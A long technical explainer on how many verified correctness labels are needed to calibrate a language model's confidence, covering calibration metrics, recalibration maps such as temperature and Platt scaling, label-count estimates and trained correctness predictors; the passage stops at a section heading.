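# How Much Ground Truth It Takes to Calibrate a Model's Uncertainty

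## What calibration means and what correctness labels are needed for

A language model can give each of its answers a confidence from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the answer is correct. The model is calibrated when these confidences match how often it is right, so that about eighty of every hundred answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Calibration matters to anyone deciding which answers to use as they are and which to have a person check.

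Models are often poorly calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this was true of the image and text classifiers of the time, and that bigger networks tended to be more overconfident. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues found that the open language models of the time also gave badly calibrated probabilities when asked for them, and that more capable models did no better.

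Correcting a model's stated confidence, and checking whether the correction worked, requires gold labels, which are verified judgements that a particular answer is correct or incorrect. Each label takes money or someone's time to obtain, and in medicine or law that person is an expert. The question is how many gold labels are needed before a model's stated confidence can be trusted.

### How to measure confidence

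Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite set of answers can test this directly, because confidence can take any value in the range and few answers share exactly the same one. The usual workaround is to group answers with similar confidence and to compare, within each group, the average confidence with the share of answers that are correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of the groups:

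$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of groups, $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are that group's accuracy and average confidence. A perfect score is zero, but the measured value depends on how the answers are grouped and can understate the true error.

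Calibration always refers to a particular set of answers. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*. One version of a model is right 50% of the time and a later version 70%, and both report 60% confidence on every answer. The ECE is 0 for their pooled answers but 0.1 for each version alone.

Discrimination is separate from calibration. It is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of the overall confidence level. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

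The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower is better, and in expectation nobody can beat the score that comes from reporting the true probabilities.

### Two models with opposite faults

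Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and get the same 700 right. Model A reports 70% confidence on every answer. Model B reports 99% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 0.28 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Model B with its two values corrected | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Model A has a single group, with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.7, so its ECE is 0. All 210,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Model B has two groups, one for each stated confidence. The 99% group is off by 0.01, and the 90% group, where every answer is wrong, is off by 0.90. Weighting these errors by group size gives an ECE of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277. Model B's AUROC is 1 because every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

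The two faults hurt different users. Model A's confidence scores can be used to forecast that a batch of 1,000 answers contains about 300 errors, but they don't help anyone find those errors. With Model B, a user who accepted every answer at 90% confidence or above would let all 300 errors through, but a reviewer who checked the 300 answers with the lowest confidence would catch them all.

By the Brier score Model A looks slightly better, which is odd, because Model B is one small correction away from perfection. Splitting the score into parts clears this up:

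$$\text{Brier} = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) - \text{resolution} + \text{miscalibration}$$

The first term depends only on the overall accuracy $\bar{y}$ and is 0.21 for both models. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and its confidence. Model A scores zero on both. Model B has the largest resolution possible here, 0.21, but its miscalibration of 0.243 more than cancels the benefit. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) traces such splits of the Brier score to papers by Sanders in 1963 and Murphy in 1973.

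Real signals show a milder version of the same contrast, in which the signal with the lower ECE is the less useful one. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. They compared the confidence a model stated with the agreement among ten of its answers to the same question. On 842 test questions, of which the models got 28% right, stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.037 against 0.070. But agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Stated confidence had a low ECE for much the same reason as Model A, because it stayed near the overall accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 0.50 after recalibration.

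A model like Model A is easy to make. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to replace all its outputs with the average outcome in a labelled sample, which also destroys its ability to tell cases apart. A low ECE therefore means little without the AUROC or the Brier score. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC alone, on the grounds that the raw scales of its signals are unreliable. That is a sensible way to compare rankings, but a high AUROC doesn't show whether answers given 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time.

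### Three jobs for labels

Model A lacks a ranking, and Model B needs a new number for each of its two values. Gold labels can be used to learn the ranking, set the level of the numbers, and check the result afterward.

The first two really do come apart. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that recalibration, meaning any function applied to the existing confidence, can reduce only the miscalibration part of the loss. Information that the confidence never carried stays lost. Their example has two equally common kinds of case, one with a 90% chance of a positive outcome and one with a 10% chance, and a score that is always 0.5. The score is perfectly calibrated. It also gives up 0.16 in Brier score compared with a forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart, and no function of a constant will win that back. A function that never reverses the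 order of two values also leaves AUROC as it was, apart from ties. (A function that does reverse them can change it. Had Model B said 90% when right and 99% when wrong, its AUROC would be 0, and swapping the two values would bring it to 1.)

Setting the level can take few labels because there is little to estimate. Suppose someone grades ten of Model B's 90% answers and all ten are wrong. If the true accuracy at that value were above 26%, this would happen less than 5% of the time. Ten labels are therefore enough to show that 90% is far too high, and a few dozen would narrow the estimate considerably further.

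Learning the ranking generally takes more labels. Model A's output is constant, so it can't be used to rank answers. Ranking them requires a new score built from other information about the question and the answer, and a predictor that searches through thousands of internal quantities has far more to learn than a correction of two values. Kapoor and colleagues used about 20,000 graded answers from sixteen public datasets for their predictors of correctness, and held out 2,000 to fit a single number that rescales the output. They used this many partly because benchmark answers are plentiful, and neither amount is a minimum.

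The number of labels needed to check calibration depends on how precise the check has to be. With 100 graded answers from Model A, the observed accuracy will usually land within about 9 percentage points of the true 70%. Getting within 2 points takes about 2,000. Those figures are for a single confidence value. If a model spreads its answers over ten values, a full check needs enough labels at each one. A correction will also look better than it is on the labels used to fit it, so the check needs fresh labels. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) studied an image classifier and divided 50,000 labelled images into 20,000 to fit the correction, 5,000 to choose the groups and 25,000 to measure the remaining error.

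This is why the opening question has no single numerical answer. A developer who starts with something like Model B may need only dozens of labels to repair it, while one who starts with Model A first needs labels to obtain a ranking. If the use demands tight guarantees, either developer may need more labels to prove that the confidence estimates are good than to make them good.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, describe the role of labels a little differently. They say labels teach a model first to express confidence at all, and then to match that confidence to its accuracy. They suspect the first step can rely mostly on cheaper signals, leaving gold labels for the second. However, their main measure is AUROC, so their headline comparisons mainly show how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, not how closely it matches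 accuracy.

### What counts as one label

Papers on this subject count labels in two units, and the two counts can differ greatly. One unit is the reference answer, a question paired with its known correct answer. The other is the verdict, a judgement on one response.

Ni and colleagues count each reference answer as one annotation. For each question, they sample twenty responses from the model and generate one more by always choosing the most likely next word. Another language model grades all 21 against the reference answer, so a thousand annotations can yield 21,000 verdicts. The "thousand graded examples" in Kapoor and colleagues' work have one response each, so the same number of reference answers yields only a thousand verdicts.

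Whether to count labels by question or by response depends on which step costs more. For trivia, writing the reference answer is expensive, while a machine can compare responses with it for almost nothing. For a legal memo or a treatment plan, there may be no reference answer, so an expert has to read every response. A recipe that needs "1,000 annotations" of 21 responses each could then mean 21,000 readings. Verdicts on the same question are also partly redundant. Twenty of them give a very good estimate of how hard that question is for the model, but much less information about other questions than one verdict on each of twenty questions would.

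Reference answers can also be reused when the model changes. Wang and colleagues used the same questions and references to grade answers from successive versions of a model during training. A label that only marks an old version's response as right or wrong can be reused only if the new version gives the same answer.

Machine graders also make mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues compared the model accuracy implied by several graders with the accuracy implied by human grading on five subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the grader they went on to use, was off by 8.7 percentage points on average, GPT-4 by 4.5, and searching the response for the exact reference text by 16.8. If a grader's verdicts overstate accuracy by nine points, confidence fitted to them will also end up about nine points too high, no matter how many labels are used. The grading software in Ghosh and colleagues' study did better, with 195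 of 200 audited verdicts agreeing with a human's. But all five errors were in the same direction, with the software marking correct mathematics as wrong because of its formatting.

Even careful human annotators can disagree about the correct label. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) measures calibration against one adjudicated label per item, and cautions that trained annotators disagree about the concepts behind those labels. On such material, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it agrees with the adjudicator.

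### Where raw confidence comes from

How much correction the labels must provide also depends on the starting signal. *Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts the usual signals into four families: the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states in words, the agreement among its repeated answers, and its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output.

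The first three give a ranking before anyone has graded any answers, though the ranking may be poor. Word probabilities suit multiple-choice questions. They work less well in free text, where a model divides its probability among all the ways of phrasing the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City". Stated confidence tends to bunch at the top of the scale. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Agreement spreads answers out better, but it takes about ten times as much computing when it uses ten samples.

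Activations are different because nobody can read a confidence directly from several thousand numbers. A small predictor has to learn which patterns in them go with correct answers, either from gold labels or from a proxy signal. A proxy signal is an easily obtained quantity, such as the model's agreement with itself, that tends to track correctness without checking it.

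## Correcting an existing confidence score with tens to hundreds of labels

A recalibration map takes a model's raw confidence and returns a corrected one. To build it, someone labels a sample of the model's answers as right or wrong and fits the map to those labels. The model and its answers stay the same. The common maps differ mostly in how many parameters they have to fit, from one to thirty or more.

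### The maps, from one parameter upward

The simplest maps work on log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at a confidence of 50% and 2.2 at 90%. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives the two most common ones in this form:

$$\text{temperature scaling: } q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{Platt scaling: } q = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b\bigr)$$

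Here $p$ is the raw confidence, $q$ is the corrected one, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. People usually choose $T$, or $a$ and $b$, by minimising the log loss on the graded answers. Log loss is the average of $-\ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$, so a confident mistake raises it a lot.

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence toward 50%. With $T = 2$, 99% becomes 91% and 90% becomes 75%. But no temperature can move a confidence across 50%, so this method can't correct Model B from the earlier example, whose 90% answers were all wrong. Platt scaling can, because it has a shift as well as a slope. With $a = 5$ and $b = -17$, Model B's 99% becomes 99.7% and its 90% becomes 0.2%.

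If a model gives a probability to each of several options, temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but that option's probability can fall below 50%.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the labels, without assuming a formula for the curve. The algorithm sorts the graded answers by confidence and treats each as its own block, with value 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wherever a block's average is higher than that of the next block up, it merges the two, and it continues until the averages never fall as confidence rises. Suppose eight answers, from least to most confident, are wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right. The map then gives 0 to the first answer, 1/3 to the next three, 2/3 to the three after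 that, and 1 to the last. Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, but in this example the 0 and the 1 are each based on a single answer.

Histogram binning divides the answers into $B$ bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the fraction of graded answers in its bin that were correct. It estimates $B$ separate fractions, which don't have to increase with confidence.

Dirichlet calibration is for models that spread probability over $K$ options. It takes the logarithms of all $K$ probabilities, multiplies them by a $K \times K$ matrix $W$, adds $K$ offsets $b$, and converts the result back into probabilities:

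$$q = \text{softmax}(W \ln p + b)$$

That makes $K(K+1)$ parameters, or 30 for a five-star rating scale. The extra parameters let the map move probability from any option to any other, whereas a single temperature can only sharpen or flatten the whole distribution.

### Why these maps can't fix a bad ranking

Temperature scaling of a single confidence, Platt scaling with a positive slope and isotonic regression never reverse the order of two confidences, so they leave the ranking unchanged apart from any ties they create. This holds however many labels are used to fit them.

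This holds for maps that take only the confidence as input. Temperature scaling over several options also uses the other options' probabilities, so it can reorder answers a little. Suppose one answer has option probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and another has 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. At $T = 2$ the top probabilities become 0.41 and 0.44, so the second answer now ranks above the first. The new order isn't guaranteed to be better, because $T$ is chosen for its effect on the level of the probabilities.

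### What each parameter costs in labels

A flexible map can fit the truth more closely, but it also fits more of the noise in a small sample. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, weigh the two effects with a rule from the standard theory of maximum-likelihood estimation. For a map with $d$ parameters fitted on $n$ labels,

$$\text{expected excess log loss} \approx \delta + \frac{d}{2n}.$$

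The term $\delta$ is how much worse the family's best member is than the best available map, a gap that would remain even with unlimited labels. The second term is the error added by estimating the parameters from a sample.

The $d/(2n)$ figure follows from the curvature of the loss near the best setting. There, an error in one parameter raises the loss by half the curvature times the squared error. Higher curvature also lets the labels determine the parameter more precisely, with a variance of about $1/(n \times \text{curvature})$. The curvature therefore cancels in the expected increase in loss, leaving $1/(2n)$ per parameter, or $d/(2n)$ for all $d$. The cancellation is exact only in large samples and when the family of corrections contains the true one.

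| Map | Parameters | Cost at 20 labels | Cost at 100 | Cost at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Dirichlet calibration, five options | 30 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

For scale, a forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question has a log loss of 0.69. Estimating one or two parameters from 100 labels adds a negligible amount of loss by comparison, but estimating thirty adds a substantial amount.

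For confidence in a single answer, log loss can be converted to an error in percentage points, which is easier to picture. Stating $q$ when the true probability is $p$ raises the expected log loss by about $(q-p)^2/(2p(1-p))$. Setting this equal to $d/(2n)$ gives a typical error of $\sqrt{d\,p(1-p)/n}$. At 70% accuracy with 100 labels, the typical error is 4.6 points with one parameter and 6.5 with two. A histogram with 30 bins would typically be off by 25 points because each bin holds only about three labels.

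Solving the same formula for the number of labels gives rough counts. Reaching a typical error of 5 points takes about 84 labels for one parameter, 168 for two and 2,520 for thirty. Reaching 2 points takes about six times as many. These counts leave out the misfit $\delta$.

Counting parameters can overstate how many labels a large map needs if the fitting procedure penalises extreme settings. In the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, which covers nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, Dirichlet calibration and its unpenalised relative, matrix scaling, barely beat a single temperature. Structured matrix scaling has just as many parameters as matrix scaling, but its penalties adapt to the number of labels and classes, and it ranked first on average among the methods for several classes. Among the methods for two classes, Platt scaling on log-odds and two close relatives ranked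 highest. Binning methods often made the Brier score worse, even where they lowered the ECE. The benchmark contains no language models, so the rankings may not carry over to them exactly.

### Combining a smooth curve with bins

Kumar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about label counts by a different route. They measure calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, and ask how many samples it takes to bring that gap down to a target $\epsilon$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the answers are:

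- $1/\epsilon^2$ for scaling methods such as Platt scaling, provided some member of the family is that well calibrated;
- $B/\epsilon^2$ for histogram binning with $B$ output values;
- $B + 1/\epsilon^2$ for their own method, the scaling-binning calibrator.

With a target of 5 points and ten output values, these expressions come to 400, 4,000 and 410. The theory leaves the constants unknown, so only the ratios are meaningful. The factor of $B$ for histogram binning is the $d$ in the earlier formula, since every bin needs its own estimate.

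Why bin at all, if a smooth curve takes fewer labels? The reason is that nobody can measure the true calibration error of a map with a continuous range of outputs, whereas a map with a few fixed outputs can be checked. The scaling-binning calibrator gets fixed outputs without paying the full price of histogram binning. It splits the sample into three parts and uses one for each step:

1. Fit a smooth function, such as a Platt curve, to the labels in the first part by minimising squared error.
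2. Run the second part through that function and choose bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of outputs.
3. Run the third part through the function, average its outputs within each bin, and use that average as the bin's final value.

In step 3, histogram binning would instead average the labels, which are each 0 or 1. Averaging the outputs of a smooth function gives a stable estimate from far fewer examples, because the outputs within one bin lie close together.

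The second and third steps don't use the grades. Someone with 200 graded answers and 10,000 ungraded ones could therefore fit the curve to all 200 and use the ungraded answers for the bins, so increasing $B$ would not require more grading. The theorem's sample bound, $B + 1/\epsilon^2$, doesn't distinguish graded from ungraded answers, so it overstates the number of gold labels the method needs.

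The guarantee requires the graded answers to be independent draws from the same source as the later ones. The family of curves must have a fixed number of parameters, be smooth, and never give two different inputs the same output. There must also be a single best curve that the fit would find with unlimited data. Even then, the guarantee is only that the squared error is at most twice that of the best curve in the family, plus $\epsilon^2$, so binning won't fix a family in which every curve fits badly.

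In simulations where these conditions held, doubling the labels halved the squared calibration error of both binning methods, and going from 5 bins to 20 multiplied histogram binning's squared error by 3.7 but left scaling-binning's about the same, all as predicted. On real image classifiers, with 1,000 labels and 100 bins, scaling-binning had about a fifth of histogram binning's error on ImageNet. On the easier CIFAR-10 dataset, histogram binning did better with few bins. Kumar and colleagues also found that reusing all the data in every step worked better in practice than splitting it, although their proof requires the split.

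### Five parameters that suit the task

A map can also need fewer labels if its parameters match the mistakes a model tends to make. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge tested this on models that read a text and give a probability to each point on an ordered scale, such as one to five stars. The gold label here is the true rating rather than whether an answer is correct, but the estimation problem is much the same.

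A model that reads reviews half a star too harshly probably does so across the scale. A temperature can't correct this, because it can't move probability to a neighbouring rating in a consistent direction. Dirichlet calibration can, but it has to learn the correction with 30 separate parameters. CORDIAL uses five:

$$\hat{p}(z) = \rho \sum_{y} q(y)\, G(z \mid s y + t) + (1-\rho)\,\pi(z), \qquad G(z \mid c) \propto e^{-\kappa (z-c)^2}$$

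The model's probability for each rating $y$, after adjustment by a temperature, is $q(y)$. The map moves each rating to $sy + t$, where $s$ stretches or compresses the scale and $t$ shifts it, then spreads it into a small bell curve whose narrowness is $\kappa$. It mixes the result, with weight $\rho$, with $\pi$, the overall distribution of ratings in the labelled sample. Because the map has only five parameters, it is also feasible to average over many plausible settings instead of using only the best one. Averaging lowered the log loss by up to 0.134 with ten or fewer labels and made no difference with 100 or more.

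The full method blends four versions of the five-parameter map with temperature scaling, ordinal regression and vector scaling, which gives every option its own slope and offset. The headline results are for this whole blend. To test what the five-parameter maps contributed, Wang, Wang and Halgamuge replaced them with simpler or fully flexible ones, and with 20 labels the blend did worse by 0.031 to 0.067.

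CORDIAL was tested on Amazon reviews of music, beauty products and software, and on MOSEI, which contains video transcripts with seven levels of sentiment. On the main model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, CORDIAL with 20 labels did as well as Dirichlet calibration with 79 to 132 labels. Across four models, it had the lowest log loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 settings with 5 to 100 labels. Putting the same labels into the prompt as examples gave similar accuracy but a log loss 2.3 to 3.3 times as high.

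With enough labels the flexible map should win, because its misfit is smaller. Setting the two expected losses equal gives the crossover point,

$$n^* = \frac{d_{\text{flexible}} - d_{\text{simple}}}{2\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is now the gap between the best that each family can do. For a five-star scale the numerator is 30 − 5 = 25, so a gap of 0.018 puts the crossover at about 700 labels.

| Dataset | CORDIAL's lead over Dirichlet at 20 labels | Dirichlet's lead at 2,000 labels | Predicted crossover | Observed crossover |
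|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.509 | 0.018 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Beauty | 0.585 | 0.022 | 565 | 500 |
| Software | 0.590 | 0.042 | 297 | 500 |
| MOSEI | 0.690 | 0.009 | 2,746 | 2,000 |

All four predictions are within a factor of two, but this is a weaker test than it looks because the values of $\delta$ came from the same experiments at large $n$. Someone with 20 labels doesn't know the gap, so they can't work out in advance when to switch. The table suggests this hardly matters, because using the flexible map too early made results worse by at least 0.5, while staying with the simple one too long made them worse by at most 0.042.

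The published losses also allow a rough check of the $d/(2n)$ rule. For one parameter, the rule predicts an improvement of 0.0225 between 20 and 200 labels. Temperature scaling improved by a similar amount on three of the datasets (0.020 to 0.029), but by far more on Music (0.149). For Dirichlet calibration on the three Amazon datasets, the rule predicts 0.675, and the actual improvements were 0.53 to 0.65. The rule seems accurate enough for choosing between one parameter and thirty, but too crude for choosing between one and two.

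### Ten labels per group

Evidence on that smaller choice comes from Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. Their subject is Laya, a small model that reads a text and a list of options, such as categories for a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. They sorted 1,065 test questions into groups by type and number of options:

| Group | Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence |
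|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3 to 5 options | 681 | 69% | 63% |
| Choice, 11 or more options | 270 | 72% | 95% |
| Score on a scale, 3 to 5 levels | 89 | 58% | 67% |
| Yes or no | 25 | 96% | 84% |

The ECE was 0.073 over all the questions together, but the four groups' own ECEs averaged 0.143. The overall figure was lower because overconfidence in one large group partly cancelled out underconfidence in another. The group with many options needed flatter predictions and the largest group needed sharper ones, so applying a single temperature to the whole set raised the overall ECE to 0.173.

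Khan and Misri then fitted a separate map for each group, varying the number of labels and testing on questions left out of the fit. Temperature scaling reduced the average group ECE to 0.089 with 10 labels per group and 0.078 with 320, so most of the improvement came from the first ten. Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling from 40 labels per group onward and ended at 0.046. Getting the error below about 0.093, or 65% of its original value, took 10 labels per group with temperature scaling, 20 with Platt scaling, 40 with histogram binning and 80 with isotonic regression.

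These label counts are upper limits. The yes-or-no group has only 25 questions, with about 20 available for fitting at a time, so it never had 40 labels. The setting called 320 per group uses roughly 630 labels in total, compared with 40 for the setting with ten per group.

Ten labels is far below the minimum in Laya's own software, which doesn't fit a temperature for a group with fewer than 2,000 examples. That minimum looks far higher than a single parameter needs, although the evidence against it comes from easy conditions. One language model wrote and labelled all the questions, so "correct" here means agreement with that model, and near-duplicate questions may appear in both the fitting and test sets. When Khan and Misri held out each of the seven question sets in turn, temperature scaling with all the available labels brought ECE down only to 0.099, compared with 0.073 on a random split.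 In a group of 25 examples, a perfectly calibrated model can have an ECE of up to about 0.20 by chance, so small differences in the four-group average mean little.

The flexible maps overfit, as expected. Isotonic regression had an error of exactly zero on the labels used to fit it, but 0.108 on fresh questions from the same split. For the yes-or-no group, every confidence it produced was exactly 0 or 1. Platt scaling also had trouble when high and low confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly in a small sample. The best slope is then infinite, and one fit reached 79,820 before Khan and Misri limited the step size.

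Fitting by group also overcame the limit on ranking. The maps hardly change the order of answers within a group, but they change how answers from different groups rank against each other, which improved the overall ranking. Suppose a company wants to keep errors to about 10% of the answers the model gives. With one cut-off on the raw confidence, the model could answer 6.9% of the questions, and 13.0% of those answers were wrong. After recalibration it could answer 46.3%, with 10.5% wrong. Using the raw confidence with a separate cut-off for each group let it answer 45.4%, so most of the gain came from knowing which group a question belonged to.

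### The sample has to contain errors

Studies commonly find that maps needing more than ten labels need about 50. *BAS* (2026) reports that isotonic regression on language models' confidence was close to its best with 50 to 100 labels and much worse with 25 or fewer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on mathematics problems, using the probability each model gave to the words of its final answer as its confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, 50 labels were enough to produce a large improvement on all three problem sets.

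The hardest set needed the fewest labels. Llama got 35% of those problems right, so a random sample of 50 contains about 32 mistakes, most of them made with high confidence, which makes the overconfidence obvious. On an easier set, where Llama got 82% right, a sample of the same size contains about nine mistakes. Qwen3-8B got 97% right on another set, where a sample of 50 has a 24% chance of containing no mistakes. Fitting a temperature to a sample with no mistakes is harmful because the best value is as close to zero as the software allows, which moves every confidence above 50% toward certainty.

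The total number of labels is therefore a poor guide when one outcome is rare. If a map only has to shift the log-odds, the standard error of that shift is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{wrong}}}},$$

and the smaller count dominates. Fifty labels split evenly give 0.28, which means the estimated odds are typically off by a factor of 1.3. With 48 right and 2 wrong, the result is 0.72, or a factor of 2. In percentage points the lopsided sample actually looks more precise, since an accuracy near 96% can't vary much. But anyone relying on those answers probably cares whether 2% or 8% of them are wrong.

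Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, separated the effect of balance from that of sample size. They trained classifiers on one of three text collections to detect five emotions, then applied them to the other two collections. A classifier trained on film subtitles might, for example, label far fewer social media posts as fearful than human annotators did. They corrected each classifier with 25, 50 or 100 labels from the new collection, or with all the labels they had reserved for correction. They then measured how much worse its Brier score was than that of a classifier trained on the new collection and corrected in the same way.

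For the film subtitles, about 50 random labels did nearly as well as the full 2,810. For GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, 50 weren't enough because each emotion is rare and small random samples often contained no example of it. When Öhman and Koufakou made sure that the sample included comments with and without the emotion, 25 labels did nearly as well as all 5,426.

Some of that difference comes from their procedure, which left the classifier uncorrected whenever a sample contained only one outcome. Nobody can guarantee that a sample will contain both outcomes without knowing the labels beforehand. If 2% of comments express fear, a random sample of 25 will contain no examples of it 60% of the time, and finding ten examples takes about 500 labels. Someone who deliberately looks for the rare outcome can find those examples with fewer labels, but then has to reweight the sample,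 or the calibration map will overestimate that outcome's probability.

With the full reserved sets, a single shift in log-odds removed about 72% of the excess error. Adding a slope raised this to 74%, while isotonic regression removed 79%. The shift is probably the first parameter to fit when a model is applied to data where the outcome is more or less common than before. Temperature scaling doesn't include a shift.

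Extra labels barely helped on the third collection, a set of social media posts called BRIGHTER. Its full reserved set has only 115 posts, so the experiment couldn't have shown slow progress over thousands of labels. Isotonic regression cut the excess error for surprise from 0.166 to 0.073, but much of what remains comes from ranking posts in the wrong order, which no increasing function of the old score can fix. The classifier trained on subtitles ranks BRIGHTER's posts for surprise quite differently from one trained on BRIGHTER itself, and where the two rankings differed most, the people who labelled the posts mostly agreed with the second.

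## Training a model to predict its own correctness from graded answers

A correctness predictor takes a question, an answer and usually the model's internal activations, and returns the probability that the answer is right. Unlike a recalibration map, it can supply a ranking of answers by how likely they are to be right. It has to learn from graded answers both which answers tend to be wrong and how high its probabilities should be.

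Training such a predictor takes more labels because it has more parameters to fit. The simplest predictor is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports 3,584 weights in such a probe for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. A probe with more weights than labels can usually match every label it trained on, including the noise, and the $d/(2n)$ rule then breaks down. With 1,000 labels, the rule would put the added log loss from estimating the weights at 1.8, far more than the total log loss of 0.69 from predicting 50% every time. Training works only because people penalise large weights or first compress the activations into fewer numbers. Only experiments can determine how many labels it then takes.

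### Three designs

Kapoor and colleagues compared three predictors on LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat versions of all three.

- The probe is a small neural network that reads the activations of the model's last layer. The model itself stays frozen.
- The LoRA predictor has the same output network but also adjusts the model by low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The activations can therefore change to suit the task.
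- LoRA with a prompt asks the model in words whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and takes the confidence from the probabilities of those two replies.

The test was MMLU, a 57-subject exam that supplied none of the training data. When the multiple-choice options were shown, the frozen probe alone beat the untrained methods. When the model had to write its own answer, good results required adjusting the model as well, and the version with the prompt did best.

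Fine-tuning can also leave the model's confidence poorly calibrated. To counter this, Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for diverging from the original model's predictions, which requires no extra labels. The penalty reduced average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108, while AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716.

### From 200 to 20,000 graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues cut the training set from about 20,000 graded answers to as few as 200 and tested on the open-ended questions. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat both baselines, which were the model's own probability that its answer was true and the agreement among ten sampled answers. ECE and AUROC kept improving with more labels, but the gains shrank after about 5,000. This is an early result on models from 2023. Ni and colleagues later used a predictor trained only on gold labels as the baseline for their cheaper method.

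The label counts on the curve start at 200, so they can't include the 2,000 labels held out for temperature scaling. The main comparison reports ECE after temperature scaling, but Kapoor and colleagues don't say whether they also rescaled the predictors on the curve. If they did, the ECE shown at 1,000 labels required 3,000 labels. Rescaling wouldn't change the AUROC.

A single temperature needs far fewer than 2,000 labels, though. By the estimate in the previous section, about 84 would reduce its typical error to 5 percentage points. Someone repeating the experiment could probably manage with around 1,100 graded answers in total.

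### What the predictor learns

A predictor could rely on whether the answer fits the question, or only on which topics the model does badly on, such as organic chemistry. To separate the two, Kapoor and colleagues kept the questions and the correctness labels but replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones. The predictor could then learn only which questions tend to go with errors. It did about as well as the frozen probe, and clearly worse than the same design trained on the real answers. So a good part of what these predictors learn is how hard the question is for the model, and the rest comes from the answer.

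Models trained to predict correctness from graded answers don't seem to depend on privileged access to the answering model's own knowledge. Mistral 7B was better at predicting LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes than LLaMA-2 7B was. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers without using the answering model, did about as well as the frozen probe. People using a closed model can therefore grade its answers and train an open model to predict its errors.

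Later work confirms that training helps a lot. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before fine-tuning and 0.73 after. Part of the difference may come from the format, since the untrained models stated their confidence in words and the trained models gave it through a probe. Confidence can also correlate highly with accuracy and still be consistently too high or too low.

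### Predicting correctness before the answer exists

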